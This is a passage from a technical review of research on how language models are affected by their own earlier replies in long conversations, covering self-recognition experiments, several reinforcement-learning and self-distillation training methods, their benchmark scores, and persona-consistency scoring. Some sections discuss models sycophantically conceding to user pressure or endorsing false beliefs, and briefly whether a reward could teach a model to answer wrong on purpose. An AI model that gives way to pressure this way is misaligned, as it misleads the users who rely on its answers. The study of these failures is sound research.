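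Suh and colleagues measured how well the assistants helped people, not whether they drifted. In WildChat, 91% of conversations have at most five user messages, but drift is most likely to matter in the longer ones. Training against persona drift would also need a simulated user who puts pressure on the assistant's character, such as by becoming distressed or insisting on a false claim for many turns. A cooperative simulated user would rarely do this.

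### Can a model recognize its own replies?

The argument for on-policy training would be stronger if models treated their own text differently from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this by having five chat models answer the same 20 simple questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all the answers while the researchers measured the entropy of its next-token predictions. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect can't come from one model writing more predictable text.

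According to the paper's abstract, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text across size classes. The comparison by size shows a smaller difference, which was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. A difference of 0.4 nats is like choosing among 1.5 times as many equally likely tokens.

On-policy training isn't necessary for this effect. G. and Lindsey compared versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from different stages of training. The model showed no effect before post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse replies extended it to text in other positions, and reinforcement learning made it somewhat larger. G. and Lindsey don't rule out that on-policy reinforcement learning produces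 a different kind of recognition.

Part of the explanation seems to be surprise, meaning how unlikely each token was under the model's own predictions. Tokens the model wrote itself are rarely surprising in this sense. When researchers changed the model's internal activations to represent more surprise, its next predictions became less certain.

Llama 3.1 70B could also report when someone else had written the start of its reply. For instance, the researchers asked it to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". It appeared to detect this by comparing the answer with a topic it had chosen while reading the question. This ability and the drop in entropy relied on different mechanisms.

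A model that can tell its own guess from something the user said could correct itself by giving the guess less weight, as it should with the early answer to the snowball problem. Training on its own conversations could then teach it when to rely less on its earlier replies.

Training on its own outputs could also make the model stick more closely to what it has said. A model that is more certain of its next words may be less likely to change direction after making a wrong statement. Tsui's blind spot is consistent with this, but Tsui planted those errors, and the model was continuing an unfinished reply, not looking back at an earlier turn. When Tsui presented models' own natural errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So they missed most of their natural errors even when the errors weren't presented as their own, possibly because they lacked the knowledge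 to spot them.

The entropy results can't answer the question, because a model can be just as certain of a correction as of a repetition. G. and Lindsey also used easy questions and didn't measure whether the models corrected mistakes. Tsui varied whose turn contained the error, but not who wrote it. A better test would put errors written by the model or by another model in an earlier assistant turn, and compare how often the model corrects each kind.

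Until someone runs that test, results from experiments with planted errors need some caution. G. and Lindsey point out that a model behaves differently after text that someone else inserted as its reply than after text it wrote. The planted totals in the adding task may therefore have affected the model more or less than its own mistakes would.

Training a model on whole conversations it generated isn't enough by itself to teach it to correct its mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts made a model's second attempt closely resemble its first, even though the model was training on its own mistakes.

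## Does reinforcement learning on whole conversations make a model less dependent on its history?

It may, but the papers mostly measure task scores instead. Reinforcement learning clearly raises the scores of small models on tasks that users reveal piece by piece. But scores can rise even if a model depends on its history as much as before, because it has become better at the task or writes fewer bad replies to reread. Only one of the three main methods was tested for how closely the trained model follows a bad reply, and only one trains on whole conversations. The tasks are mainly school maths and code, so the results are weak evidence about an assistant's character.

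### What a reward at the end can teach

All three methods use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and each attempt gets a reward, for example 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the attempt's "advantage". If one conversation in a group of four ends well, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of the model's words in each conversation in proportion to its advantage. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

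When each attempt is a whole conversation with one reward at the end, every reply in it gets the same advantage. Suppose a model gives five replies, and a false assumption in the third ruins the final answer. Training makes all five less probable, including the two good replies before the mistake. If the model recovers from a bad third reply in another conversation, training reinforces the bad reply along with the recovery. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

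The problem shrinks with more data, because harmful replies turn up more often in conversations that fail, but it shrinks slowly. Suppose a certain kind of early reply lowers the chance of a right final answer from 60% to 50%. The difference would reach two standard errors only after about 200 conversations with such a reply and 200 without. The groups in these experiments contain only four or eight attempts.

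In replay experiments by Li and colleagues, replacing a single reply in a failed conversation improved the outcome at fewer than a third of the positions. This suggests that a penalty on the whole conversation falls mostly on replies that would not have helped if replaced. Their method could in principle score each reply separately, but it took about six reruns per conversation.

### How a score can rise

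The invented numbers below show three kinds of improvement that lead to the same final score. Unlike the clean histories, the "bad" ones contain harmful earlier replies.

| Change after training | Score after clean histories | Score after bad histories | Share of bad histories | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50 | 50% | 60 |
| Better at the task | 76 | 56 | 50% | 66 |
| Writes fewer bad replies | 70 | 50 | 20% | 66 |
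| Depends less on bad replies | 70 | 62 | 50% | 66 |

The gap between clean and bad histories shrinks only in the last row. To detect this, researchers would have to give the model the same clean and bad histories before and after training. None of the three main papers reports such a test.

### Rewarding only the last reply

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen and colleagues avoid the credit problem by training only the last reply. Their method, RLSTA (reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors), uses conversation histories generated before training. GPT-4o split 800 school maths problems into pieces, and a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, replied after each piece. In some conversations, the user instead gave the whole problem with wrong figures and then corrected them. For each model they trained, the researchers kept 500 or 600 histories on which that model did worse than when it read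 the complete problem in one message.

A right answer earns a reward of 1, and a reply can earn a bonus of up to 1/8 for resembling what the untrained model would write. The bonus is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the untrained model gives to the reply's tokens after reading the complete problem, divided by eight. A three-token reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a mean of 0.71 and earns a bonus of 0.09. In the snowball problem, a reply that takes "three hours" from an earlier turn and adjusts it for melting should earn a small bonus, because a model that had read everything at once would be unlikely to write it.

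The table shows average scores out of 100 on three tests: maths in pieces, maths with corrections, and code in pieces. The models were trained only on maths.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO, correct answers only | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9 | 42.7 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 58.1 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

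Most of the gain came from ordinary GRPO, which added 7.5 to 11.9 points. The bonus added another 1.7 to 5.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning, which showed the models a correct answer after the same kind of history, helped much less. Accuracy on complete maths problems hardly changed after RLSTA.

Training worked about as well on another model's mistakes as on the model's own. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 57.2 after training on histories it had written and 55.3 after training on histories by Llama 3.2 3B. Llama averaged 50.0 with its own histories and 49.8 with Qwen's. This is some evidence that a model doesn't have to practise on its own mistakes, although two models of the same size probably make similar mistakes in school maths.

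#### Does the trained model copy less?

To see whether RLSTA changes how the models use their history, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how closely the reasoning in the last reply followed the reply before it. Before RLSTA, the two were usually very similar, whether the history led to a right answer or a wrong one. After RLSTA, they were still similar when the history had led the original model to a right answer, but notably less similar when it had led to a wrong one.

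This is the best evidence in these papers that training reduces dependence on bad replies, but it isn't conclusive. If the previous reply was wrong and the trained model answers correctly, its reasoning has to differ somewhat from that reply, so the drop in similarity may only reflect the higher score. The paper also gives these ratings only for RLSTA, so we don't know whether plain GRPO would have the same effect.

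One example comes closer to the right test, because both versions of the model read the same history. The user was working out the cost of physical therapy, and an earlier reply had invented an insurance policy that pays 80%. When the user gave the last detail, a rate of $125 an hour, the untrained model applied the invented coverage and answered $600. The trained model multiplied 24 hours by $125 and correctly answered $3,000. A few hundred pairs of conversations, identical except that only one contains the invented claim, would measure dependence properly.

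The paper's larger claim is that earlier replies cause more than 70% to 90% of the errors in conversations. GPT-4o produced this estimate by reading failed conversations and naming the cause. The researchers chose only problems that the model usually solved in one message. Blanking the earlier replies, as Li and colleagues did, recovered only about a seventh of the average loss. Both findings can be true, because a model may make a mistake in an earlier reply and then make it again when that reply is gone.

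RLSTA's benefit seems to add to that of reasoning. Training without reasoning traces raised Qwen3-4B's score from 58.9 to 66.9 when it answered directly, and from 76.1 to 88.4 when it reasoned first. The training didn't teach the models to ignore the conversation as a whole. On a summarizing task with tens of thousands of tokens, three of the four models improved and the other lost half a point. That task depends on documents from the user, so it doesn't show whether the models still made good use of their own replies.

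### Training a model to wait

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on whole conversations, in which it rereads its own replies. The method, RLAAR, gives a reward only at the end of the conversation. In about nine conversations out of ten, the user reveals every piece of the problem, and the model earns 1 for a right final answer. In the rest, the user stops early, and the model earns 1 only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain".

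The conversations that stop early get around part of the credit problem. While a conversation is going on, the model can't tell whether more pieces will come, so if it learns to hold back at the end of a short conversation, it also learns to hold back in the middle of a long one. Zheng and colleagues object that RLAAR, RLSTA and a third method, ICPO, give no dense supervision to middle replies. That is true of the content of those replies, but RLAAR does train the model to decide whether to answer yet.

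Early in training, a model rarely succeeds in long conversations, so nearly every reward would be zero. RLAAR therefore starts with complete problems, then splits them into two pieces, and adds a piece each time the average reward reaches 80% of its starting level, up to five pieces. The main measure is a model's accuracy on problems in pieces divided by its accuracy with all the pieces in one message. For Qwen3-1.7B, this ratio rose from 58.8% to 71.9% with the schedule and to only 63.2% without it. With a 60% threshold, the model moved on too quickly and the ratio ended at 40.9%, lower than before training.

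The ratio also improved for larger models, rising from 62.6% to 75.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 54.6% to 76.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Supervised fine-tuning on replies by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, barely changed it for either model.

In the most informative experiment, training on whole conversations with a reward only for accuracy raised Qwen3-1.7B's ratio by 5.5 points, but the share of unsolvable problems on which it abstained fell from 23.0% to 17.4%. Also rewarding abstention in a tenth of the conversations added another 7.6 points and raised that share to 68.4%. So more than half of the gain came from teaching the model to wait. Waiting helps the model avoid writing a bad reply, but if it did write one, it might follow it as readily as before.

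In one of the paper's examples, a user who hasn't yet given any figures asks how many vines Steve needs to grow his tomatoes. An untrained model assumes ten plants and answers "10". Several messages later, when it has all the facts, it again answers "10", this time by inventing a demand of 30 tomatoes a week. The trained model replies "Abstain" until the last fact arrives and then gives the right answer, 21.

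A model can learn to wait too often. When half of the training conversations rewarded abstaining, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 92.8% of the unsolvable problems, but its accuracy ratio fell to 27.4%. Waiting also doesn't help when the user starts with a complete request and changes it later, because the model has to respond before the user makes the change.

*ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without any conversations. DeepSeek-V3 removed one or two conditions from maths questions, which made them unsolvable. The model being trained earned a reward for asking for clarification, hedging or declining to answer these questions, and for giving the right answer to complete ones.

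| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.4 | 47.2 | 55.4 |

These are accuracies on school maths problems revealed in pieces. ICPO's average gain is 75% over the untrained models, and its gains over ordinary reinforcement learning are 26% and 17%. The paper mistakenly reports the 75% as the average gain over ordinary reinforcement learning. Methods that only keep the model's output varied raised the larger model's accuracy to as much as 51.6, so variety alone might explain about half of ICPO's advantage.

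Wang, Mu and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models worse at conversations by rewarding confident answers. They found that it made models answer incomplete questions directly more often, but accuracy in conversations also rose, which they attribute to better maths ability. ICPO's gains can't come from practice in reading earlier replies, because its training didn't include any earlier replies.

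RLSTA and RLAAR achieve nearly the same result in different ways. RLSTA improves the last reply after a flawed history, while RLAAR mostly keeps flaws out of the history. Chen and colleagues compared their RLSTA results for Qwen2.5-7B with the published RLAAR results. Conversational performance averaged 74.4% of single-message performance with RLSTA and 76.4% with RLAAR. These scores alone don't reveal the difference in how the methods work. RLSTA did better on maths and tool calls, and RLAAR did better on code and database queries, probably in part because its training included code.

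### Learning to revise an earlier answer

Earlier research on self-correction measured something closer to dependence on history. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Google DeepMind had a model answer a problem, read a message saying there might be an error, and answer again. The message was the same whether or not the first answer was right, so the model had to judge its own reply. The table shows accuracy on competition maths problems for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

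| Training | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Supervised, on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

Reinforcement learning on single answers improved the first attempt, but the model still made its answers worse when it revised them. SCoRe, the researchers' method, trains on both attempts in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and keeps the first close to what the original model would write, so that the model practices changing its answer. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus for correcting a wrong first answer and an equal penalty for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. First-answer accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus, so the bonus did not appear to teach the model to get first answers wrong on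 purpose.

SCoRe helped mostly by making the model less likely to change right answers to wrong ones. The model did this on 15.8% of the problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Even after training, it failed to correct about 85% of its wrong answers.

In a programming test, the supervised version of Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired faulty programs from another model, PaLM 2, about as well as the SCoRe version did (59.8% against 60.6%). When the two revised their own programs, the supervised version fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the SCoRe version rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. This seems to conflict with RLSTA's result that it hardly mattered who wrote the history. The most likely reason is that RLSTA sampled the replies it trained on from the current model, whoever wrote the history, while the supervised method here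 never did. SCoRe also tested only one round of revision, with no long history and no user arguing back.

Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) later extended the idea to written criticism in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*. They had a model solve a problem, criticize its solution and correct it. They rewarded each critique according to how often the corrections sampled after it succeeded, and penalized critiques that made things up. This beat the best competing method by 5.40 points on DeepSeek-Math-7B and 3.66 on Qwen2.5-7B.

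The same sampling could address the credit problem in conversations. Each middle reply would get its own reward, the success rate of several continuations from that point, instead of sharing one reward with the whole conversation. With five such replies and eight continuations each, one conversation would need 40 extra runs, each with a simulated user.

### Training against concessions

Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to resist user pressure works better on single messages than in conversation. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trained five open models with GRPO to resist such pressure, then tested them on kinds of pressure they had not been trained on. When a user's question already suggested an answer, the models followed the suggestion 15 to 17 percentage points less often after training. When the pressure came after the model had answered, they gave way only 0 to 4 points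 less often.

The follow-up is the case that matters for drift, because the model then reads both its own answer and the user's objection. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) introduces SMART, a method that starts training from a question, the model's own correct reply and a user's challenge to it. SMART searches for good lines of reasoning and rewards both the progress made at each step and the final outcome. This helps assign credit to the steps within one reply, but not across the several replies in which a model might slowly give way.

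All of this depends on a reward that distinguishes a justified change of mind from a concession. In maths, a checker can do that. For opinions and advice, developers often use rewards learned from people's preferences, and people may prefer to hear that they are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how optimizing for such preferences can make a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. It notes that a user's position may emerge over several messages. A reward based only on the latest exchange could therefore miss a concession the model made gradually.

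## Can a model learn to answer as if its earlier replies had been removed?

A model can learn this to some extent. Zheng and colleagues trained small models to match predictions made without their earlier replies. The models' scores rose by 13 to 15 points out of 100 on tasks revealed over several messages, but hardly changed when the same tasks were given in one message. Deleting the old replies produced similar gains. Nobody has tested whether the trained models are less affected by a bad earlier reply. Another method, designed for agents, helped one model and did almost nothing for another. These results all concern task errors. This kind of training can also make answers less varied, but researchers have not checked whether this happens in conversations.

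### A teacher that reads less

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes the usual on-policy form of self-distillation. The model answers a question, and the teacher, a copy of the model that has also read the solution, gives its own probabilities for each next token in that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The model gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning would give it one score at the end.

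Zheng and colleagues propose a method called MAIGO, in which the model works through a SHARDED task with its own earlier replies in context, as in ordinary use. For each reply before the last, the teacher's context contains the system prompt and the user's messages so far, but none of the model's earlier replies.

Suppose the snowball problem had one more message to come after the melting. The model has already said "three hours", so at some point in its next reply it gives the word "three" a probability of 70% and "five" 30%. The teacher, which hasn't seen the old reply, gives them 20% and 80%. MAIGO measures the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of probabilities with their average:

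½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for each word, *q* is the model's and *m* is the average of the two. The divergence is 0.13 in this example and would be zero if *p* and *q* were identical. Training to reduce it makes "five" more likely and "three" less likely. The loss for a whole reply is the average divergence over its tokens.

For the last reply, the teacher reads all the user's messages followed by the complete task in one block. The block only restates what the user has said and doesn't contain the answer, and the training doesn't use a checker to grade the model's replies. But it needs tasks that exist in both FULL and SHARDED form.

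### The reliability weight

A reply can differ so much from what the teacher would write that the teacher's predictions are a poor guide. MAIGO therefore multiplies the loss for each middle reply by the weight *m* / (*m* + δ). Here δ is the average absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the model and the teacher give to the reply's tokens, and *m* is now the median δ of the middle replies up to that point.

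Suppose δ is 0.01, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 for four replies in a row. With these invented values, the weights are 0.50, 0.34, 0.40 and 0.22. The first δ is close to zero because there are no earlier replies to remove, so the model and the teacher read the same text. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the opening reply.

Oddly, this weighting gives the least correction to the replies that the old history has changed the most. Robert and Qader describe work on maths problems in which distillation helped mainly when the model had gone wrong, which suggests the opposite weighting.

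### One training step

1. With a probability of 20%, the model answers a complete problem in one message. Training keeps its predictions close to the teacher's on the same text, to protect FULL performance, and the process skips to step 5.
2. Otherwise, the model goes through a whole SHARDED conversation, replying after each user message.
3. The software picks one middle reply at random, compares it with the teacher's predictions and multiplies the loss by the weight.
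4. It compares the last reply with the predictions of the teacher that has read the restated task, and adds the two losses.
5. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total. The teacher then moves 1% of the way towards the updated model.

The teacher changes more slowly than the model, which keeps the training target steadier. After the 100 steps in the main experiment, about 37% of the teacher (0.99¹⁰⁰) still came from the original model.

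### Scores on four tasks

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate version of each model for school maths, tool calls, database queries and Python functions, using about 6,400 examples per task. They compared MAIGO with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO with a reward for right answers, and RLSTA, which also rewards replies that resemble what the model would write after reading the whole problem. The table shows average percentage accuracy across the four tasks.

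| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, FULL | Qwen2.5-7B, SHARDED | Qwen2.5-3B, FULL | Qwen2.5-3B, SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 52.8 | 66.0 | 43.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.5 | 53.0 | 63.3 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 79.0 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 46.1 |
| RLSTA | 79.4 | 57.6 | 65.6 | 47.9 |
| MAIGO | 78.6 | 66.1 | 67.5 | 58.2 |

The result also held for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family, whose score rose from 50.7 to 66.1 in SHARDED and from 71.2 to 73.6 in FULL. Qwen2.5-7B's FULL score changed by no more than 2.3 points on any task. More than half of its SHARDED gain came from tool calls, where accuracy rose from 17.8% to 46.8%.

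MAIGO's lead over the reinforcement learning methods may be partly because they learned more slowly. Zheng and colleagues trained every method for 100 steps, but the reinforcement learning methods used a learning rate about a seventeenth of MAIGO's. With more steps they might have caught up. In the RLSTA paper, the same Qwen2.5-7B gained 11.9 points from GRPO and 13.6 from RLSTA, compared with 2.4 and 4.8 in this comparison, although the two papers used different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

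Zheng and colleagues also report results only on the kinds of task that the models trained on, whereas models trained with RLSTA on maths improved on code as well. A single version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on all four kinds did at least as well as the versions trained on one kind each, with 68.3% in SHARDED and 78.3% in FULL, so the method doesn't need a separate model for each task.

### What the model learned to do

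In one test conversation, the user asked for the difference between Alice's age and Erica's. Later messages said that Erica is 30, Beth is 5 years older than Erica, and Alice is 7 years older than Beth. The untrained model answered "5" after the third message and "7" after the fourth, each time repeating the latest figure. The trained model also answered "5" too early, but then gave the right answer, 12.

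The trained model learned to revise its early guess, whereas RLAAR mostly teaches a model to wait. In one tool-call example, the trained model invented a revenue of $500,000 for a company before the user had given one, then replaced it when the user supplied the real figure. Across all the tool-call tasks, training raised accuracy by only 7 points when the user had revealed 80% of the information, but by 30 points when the user had revealed everything. Both gains come from a single training run.

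The trained model still made some mistakes. When a user wanted stock prices for four companies over four different periods, it kept all four periods but requested every period for every company.

Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method changed.

| Version | FULL | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|
| MAIGO | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| No training on middle replies | 79.2 | 61.6 |
| Equal weights for middle replies | 79.3 | 62.8 |
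| Teacher reads only the complete task before the last reply | 77.6 | 65.9 |
| No training on complete problems | 77.8 | 63.8 |

Training on the last reply alone gives about two-thirds of the gain. Training on the middle replies adds the rest, and how they are weighted seems to matter. But the average weight during training was only about 0.43 to 0.52. If the equal-weight version used a weight of one, as the paper's comparison suggests, it also gave the middle replies about twice as much total weight, which could explain its lower score.

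The paper doesn't report a version whose teacher reads the earlier replies, or one whose teacher reads the user's messages before the last reply without the restated task. So we can't tell how much of the gain comes from removing the replies, from restating the task, or from this style of training in general.

### Training compared with deletion

To check that earlier replies were hurting the untrained model's answers, Zheng and colleagues took its finished conversations, deleted all its replies before the last one, and had it write the last one again. The table compares this replay with the results of training Qwen2.5-7B. All figures are percentages of correct answers in SHARDED.

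| Task | Replies kept | Replies deleted | Gain | Before training | After MAIGO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.8 | 54.5 | 37.7 | 17.8 | 46.8 | 29.0 |
| School maths | 60.2 | 78.0 | 17.8 | 70.5 | 82.5 | 12.0 |
| Database queries | 38.2 | 43.2 | 5.0 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 7.8 |
| Python functions | 74.4 | 79.9 | 5.5 | 80.6 | 85.2 | 4.6 |

Deletion improves scores more than training does on every task except database queries, although training has the higher final score on every task except tool calls. The gains are a fairer comparison because the two halves of the table use different scoring, and the untrained model's scores differ by up to 10 points between them. In the training results, another model decides whether a reply is an attempt at an answer and, for maths and database queries, extracts the answer. In the replay, a program checks the whole last reply.

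Training came closest to matching deletion on maths, where Zheng and colleagues also checked the trained model's replies directly. Training raised accuracy from 63.0% to 79.9%, a gain of 16.9 points, compared with 17.8 points from deleting the earlier replies. The two remedies are therefore about equally good on this task. The Python result is too uncertain to rank them, because deletion produced a net gain of only nine problems out of 164.

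These gains from deletion are larger than those Li and colleagues got by replacing replies with "Acknowledged", perhaps because of the placeholder or because the models were different. Deletion also falls well short of closing the gap. On tool calls, the untrained Qwen model got 82.2% right in FULL, about 28 points more than it did with its replies deleted.

The replay used only the untrained model. Repeating it on the trained model would test whether training had made the model less dependent on its earlier replies. If it had, deleting those replies should help the trained model much less than it helped the untrained one.

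Training avoids having to choose which replies to delete during a conversation, and the replies stay available if the user refers to them. But it isn't clear that a trained model would still use them, because the simulated user in these tasks reveals facts about the problem and never asks about a reply. If a training conversation contained "The second one is not working", the list would be missing from the teacher's context, and the teacher's predictions would push the model towards asking which one the user means. The reliability weight should reduce this effect, because a reply that depends on the missing list would have a low probability under the teacher and get a low weight, but the last reply has no such weight.

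### Preferring what the model does after a short history

Wan and colleagues, who proposed clearing old rounds on a schedule, also tried to train agents not to copy their past actions. In their method, Context Preference Learning, the model chooses two actions at the same point in a task, one after reading the full history and one after reading only the last six rounds. The agent carries out the first action, so its history keeps filling with weaker decisions. Training then treats the second as the better action.

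Nobody checks whether the preferred action in each pair was better. The method relies on the observation that agents do worse on average with long histories. Wan and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs from each of their eight simulated environments, using only points at least 20 steps into a task and dropping pairs in which both actions were the same.

They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares how far training has moved the probability of each action from where it started:

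loss = −log σ(β × [change in log-probability of the preferred action − change in log-probability of the rejected action])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Training computes these probabilities from the short history alone, so it does not train the model to ignore a long one.

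The table gives average scores across the eight environments before and after training, with four ways of handling the history at test time.

| History at test time | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Clipping | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
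| Clipping with summaries | 68.8 | 70.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 |

Training improved Qwen by 4.6 points when it saw the full history, while clipping the history improved the untrained model by 14.5. The trained model was therefore still far from acting as if the old rounds were gone. Nearly half of the 4.6 points came from one environment, online shopping, where the score rose from 23.3 to 40.5.

The 7.6-point gain that Wan and colleagues highlight is the difference between the untrained Qwen model using the last six rounds and the trained one using clipping. About half of it comes from clipping alone.

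Llama barely changed, which Wan and colleagues attribute to its weaker tendency to copy. In a crafting game, for example, Llama repeated its previous action 6% of the time, compared with 28% for Qwen. After training, when Qwen had the full history, its attention to the matching positions in its earlier replies fell by 14.5%, a larger drop than in its attention to those replies overall. This is consistent with the training reducing copying but doesn't prove it.

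As with clipping, the short history also leaves out the environment's messages, so the training doesn't target self-conditioning alone. The training pairs also came from the same eight environments that Wan and colleagues used for testing. To check whether the model had just memorized those environments, they repeated the training while adjusting only 0.02% of its parameters, and the score with clipping still rose from 68.9 to 71.0. This makes memorization less likely, but a test in a new environment would be stronger evidence.

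The preference pairs come from the model as it was before training, so this method, unlike MAIGO, isn't fully on-policy. Training on pairs collected from the Qwen3-8B family also improved the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 50.9 to 52.7.

### Side effects of self-distillation

Self-distillation can make a model's answers more alike. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared it with GRPO on science questions, measuring how often a single answer was right and how often at least one of 16 was. A model that always solves a problem the same way gains little from the extra tries.

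| Model | Training | One answer right | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

In a second test, models had to find paths through small graphs, and the training examples included both short and long routes to the target. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues removed some routes, the self-distilled model mostly failed because it had learned to rely on the easy ones.

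They attribute this to the teacher's extra information, which in these tests was a correct answer sampled from the model itself. Suppose the model solves a problem by method A 80% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and reading a solution doubles the teacher's odds of using the same method. The teacher will usually have read a solution by method A, so method A's share rises from 80% to about 86% under their formula for the best policy in this training, assuming no penalty for moving away from the original model. Reinforcement learning rewards both methods equally, so its best policy keeps the 80/20 split.

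This mechanism doesn't apply directly to MAIGO, because its teacher doesn't read a sample answer, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues limit their analysis to teachers that do. But MAIGO trains the last reply with the reverse KL divergence, Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*), which only weakly penalizes a model for neglecting alternative wordings. Suppose the teacher gives two wordings 50% each and the model gives one of them 99%. The reverse KL is 0.64, while the forward KL, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), is 1.61, a much larger penalty for neglecting the other wording. Robert and Qader report that reverse KL gave the best performance and the lowest diversity in an early comparison, and that later work found it speeds up the loss of diversity.

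Training can also change a model's style. In the work on maths that Robert and Qader review, a teacher model that has been given the solution has little need for words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the model it trains learns to use them less, though they often mark points where a model reconsiders. In one set of experiments, this kind of training made reasoning models up to 17% worse but helped models tuned to follow instructions without long reasoning. Zheng and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models of this second kind.

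MAIGO may have a milder effect. Drawing on robotics research, Robert and Qader suggest that a teacher's extra information is safe if the student could infer it from its own input. Everything in the input to MAIGO's teacher is already in the conversation, except the wording of the restated task.

None of these side effects has been tested in conversation. The review covers maths, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues used single questions. Zheng and colleagues report accuracy on the four tasks and say their results don't establish safety or refusal behaviour in open conversation. Wan and colleagues checked their trained Qwen model on two standard sets of exam questions, and its scores stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's.

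Training could also harm conversations in ways that single questions can't reveal. For example, a program's variable names may appear only in the model's earlier replies, which are hidden from MAIGO's teacher. Training the model towards the teacher's predictions might therefore make it worse at keeping those names. The scoring wouldn't detect this, because variable names don't affect whether a program passes its tests.

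## Does on-policy training keep a persona stable over a long conversation?

On-policy training seems to help small models stay in an assigned role for up to 60 turns. In the only experiment that isolates the effect of training on the model's own conversations, that training accounts for a little under half of the gain over supervised fine-tuning. There is much less evidence about the default character of a deployed assistant, which tends to drift in a different direction. Depending on how researchers score consistency, training for it could teach a model to stick to a character it should drop.

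### How to score a character

A reply can be out of character in many ways. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures of persona consistency. Each is the share of yes-or-no verdicts from a judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, that are favourable.

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of a speaker's lines that fit the character description. The judge reads one line at a time, without the conversation.
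- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines after the first that clash with none of the speaker's earlier lines. The judge reads the conversation but not the description.
- **Q&A consistency** uses five multiple-choice questions that the judge writes about the description. The model answers them in a separate prompt, which contains the description and the conversation so far. The score is the share of answers that match the description.

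A judge can miss a persona's drift, as one of their conversations shows. Ethan's description said that he grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery, but in his first line he claimed to come from the Pacific Northwest and to work in search and rescue. The judge marked this line and the rescue story that followed as contradictions, but it passed the next three lines, in which Ethan talked about his years at the same invented non-profit. On their own, those lines fit a man who cares about the environment. The conversation scored 0.6, although Ethan never returned to the biography he was given.

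The Q&A measure has a different weakness. Its prompt repeats the persona description, so a model may answer correctly by reading the prompt even if its ordinary replies have drifted.

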